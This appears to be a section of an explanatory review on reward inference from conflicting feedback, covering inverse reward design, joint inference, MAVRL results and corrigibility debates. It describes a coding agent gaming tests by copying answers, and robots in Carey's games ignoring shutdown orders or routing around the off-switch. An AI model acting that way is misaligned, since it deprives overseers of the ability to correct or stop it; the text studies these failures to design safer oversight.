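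To find out which source is biased, the developer needs a third assessment that is more trustworthy than either, such as one from an engineer who spends an hour trying each patch on new inputs without seeing its scores. If the engineer is unbiased with an error variance of 0.25, 25 patches are enough to measure the tests' bias with a standard error of 0.14 and the reviewers' bias with a standard error of 0.41. Tao and colleagues used the known solutions to the maths problems for this purpose.

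The developer should choose the episodes to audit at random from the current agent's work, regardless of the weights the arbiter has set. Otherwise the audit will miss the same errors the arbiter misses.

### Treating both signals as evidence

Joint inference assumes one hidden objective and estimates which objective would best explain all the feedback, instead of setting a weight for each signal.

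Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and link every option to something the robot might do. If a person switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the robot learns that the person preferred it to stop where it was over finishing what it had started. People pick better options more often:

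P(choice | objective) = exp(β × value of choice) / Σ exp(β × value of option)

The sum covers all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and β has the same meaning in both. If pieces of feedback are independent given the objective, their probabilities multiply.

Suppose the hidden objective is either "pass these tests", which makes patch A worth 1.0 and patch B 0.8, or "repair the function", which makes them worth 0.3 and 0.9. With β = 5, a reviewer would prefer B with probability 0.27 under the first objective and 0.95 under the second. If the two objectives start out equally likely, one preference for B raises the probability of "repair the function" to 78%, and a second independent one raises it to 93%. With β = 1, the first preference would raise it only to 59%. So β still determines how much a preference counts, but it describes people's behaviour, so a developer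 can check it against their actual choices.

A measured reward can enter the same calculation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. In the main example, a designer trains a robot on a map of dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. Any reward for lava, positive or negative, would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the written reward carries no information about lava. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and if it plans for the worst plausible objective, it goes around it.

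In another version, two sensors agree during training but later disagree about lava, and the robot heads for the target that both sensors recognise. This is close to the coding agent's problem. If a developer chose the tests when the agent couldn't open the test file, an agent that passed them had also repaired the function. The choice of tests is therefore no evidence that the developer wants copied answers.

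With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava when the map labelled each type of terrain, but it did much worse when it had to rely on a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The method also avoids unexpected good outcomes, and it can't recover an objective that its designers left out of the list of possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

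### A recent test with four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) made joint inference practical for larger problems. The system learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops without anyone setting weights between them. Each type of feedback has its own probability model. In the model for stops, for example, a person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate. A neural network estimates a mean and a variance for the reward of each action, and training adjusts the network to make all the recorded feedback as likely as possible without letting its estimates move too far from a prior.

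They tested it in six simulated environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on all four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100. In Lunar Lander, a landing game, these agents scored 93.5, compared with 59.9 when the researchers trained separate reward models and averaged them, much as Metz and colleagues had done the year before. But agents trained on demonstrations alone scored 115.7 there, so adding other types of feedback can make the result worse. When the total amount of feedback was fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture on the small grids.

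The researchers also made the simulated people less reliable than the system assumed. These are the scores in a grid with a cliff, averaged over ten runs:

| Feedback with the wrong reliability | That type alone, before and after | All four types, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2, 46.9 | 100, 90.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4, 15.0 | 100, 38.1 |
| Ratings | 41.1, 29.6 | 100, 100 |
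| Stops | 84.1, 29.0 | 100, 100 |
| All of them | | 100, 43.2 |

Combining types of feedback protected the agent well against bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not against bad demonstrations. The grid experiments used just one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, yet trusting that demonstration too much was enough to spoil the result. A demonstration covers many actions, and the system assumed that the demonstrator had chosen nearly all of them well.

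All the feedback came from programs that behaved much as the probability models assumed, apart from these deliberate errors. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be biased or inconsistent. None of the four types was a test score, so applying the method to coding would require another model of how test suites go wrong.

### When the model of the human is wrong

The main objection to joint inference is that it moves the misspecification from the weight into the model of the human. For example, if the system assumes that reviewer scores and test scores each equal the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, multiplying the probabilities gives the same inverse-variance weighting as before. If reviewers score a patch 2 and the tests score it 8, the estimate is 7.65 with a variance of 0.235, and the variance would be the same if the two scores had agreed.

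Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, argue that a sharp conflict between reward models should make an agent less certain, because it suggests that at least one of them is wrong. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her stated preference favours the $9 flight, and her history favours the $1 flight. Averaging the two sets of priorities would select the $2 flight, which neither source recommends. Their method instead gives some probability to all the compromises between the two, so the assistant asks Alice before booking. Where both sources recommend the same behaviour, the assistant can act without asking, which keeps it useful but gives no protection when both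 are wrong in the same way.

How accurate does a model of people have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. An arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred objective, if the error falls on exactly the actions in the data. But if people's choices respond smoothly to what they want, then on average

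squared error in the objective ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the human

where c is larger when choices reveal the objective more sharply. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. Experiments with simulated biases and real demonstrations supported the encouraging result. I would be slower to rely on it in training, though, because an agent that searches for whatever reviewers misjudge is closer to an adversary than ordinary human biases are.

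The type of error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Short-sighted people, for instance, can be quite informative to a system that models them as short-sighted. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes about which options a person had. In the worst case, these mistakes lead a robot to infer the opposite of the true objective. Reviewers who read only the agent's summary were choosing between summaries, so a system that assumes they read the code will infer that they like copied answers.

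Current practice is even cruder. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard preference model assumes that all raters share the same preferences. A common refinement gives each rater a separate β, but that β is the same in every context, so the model can't represent someone who judges layout well but leap years badly.

### Should an agent overrule the person correcting it?

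A wrong model does more damage when an agent also uses it to decide whether to accept correction. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They proved that a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders, and acts on those preferences, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, though it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

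The proof requires a correct model. In simulations, robots whose models lacked a feature the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards too many features. A coding agent that can represent only test results and speed can explain a reviewer's objection to copying only as a mistake.

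They also suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders, say, and test whether its model could account for each one taken alone. If it often couldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replied that the check can fail along with the rest of the system. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one will rate its predictions of the person's orders as perfect, and then take the bad action. If the good action is to shut down, the robot will never shut down.

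In one of Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, with both equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the −50 outcome at +54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores the order to shut down because it is certain that continuing is better. The resulting loss of 50 points in 5% of games makes the average result negative whatever the person does. If the robot is built to obey shutdown orders regardless of its values, the person can order the safe action, switch off any robot that disobeys, and average 0.9. But when the game includes a route around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that the agent has no incentive to avoid.

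*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues asked what works best on average with a good model, and they too wanted robots to err towards obedience for now. Carey was concerned with cases where the model has failed, which is when correction is most needed. Carey's concern seems more pressing for an agent trained with an arbiter that may be unreliable.

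*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes combining weights with priorities. The agent has five separate objectives, with deference to people first and the task last. The task reward is bounded, and the weight on deference is so large that the lower objectives together can't outweigh it. In the theory, this still approximately holds if the agent learns the objectives with small errors. The guarantee that people benefit also assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops the agent whenever stopping looks better. Nayebi accepts that the risk of reward hacking then depends on how well training measures each objective.

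Even a perfect model of what people want may not make an agent defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant knows which version of an operating system some file-deletion code was written for, and the user knows which version is installed. New-version code crashes a computer running the old version, while old-version code merely fails on the new one. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks permission, but 1.75 if it runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code. The assistant skips the question because it privately knows that the risk is small, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Giving the user more information can even make the best assistant ask less often.

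### Asking a person when the signals conflict

Several of these methods end by asking a person for feedback. Jeon and colleagues show how a system could choose what to ask. It calculates how much each type of feedback is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the objective, and it can also account for the time the person would spend answering. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning.

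The amount of checking depends on how often the signals conflict by chance. Suppose a developer calls in an engineer whenever reviewers and tests differ by more than 3 points. With the usual variances and normally distributed errors, this happens on about 15% of patches even if neither source is biased. If the agent copies answers on 100 of 10,000 patches and the tests overrate those by 3 points, the engineer would have to check about 50 of the copied patches and 1,440 harmless ones. The engineer would probably recognise the pattern long before finishing.

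If the reviewers saw the test results first and also overrate the copied patches by 3 points, the average gap disappears and the rule flags copied patches no more often than others. Letting the agent decide when to ask brings back Carey's problem, because an agent that is confident in a wrong model sees no reason to ask. The developer should therefore make that decision outside the agent, and spend part of the engineer's time on randomly chosen patches that scored well with both reviewers and tests.
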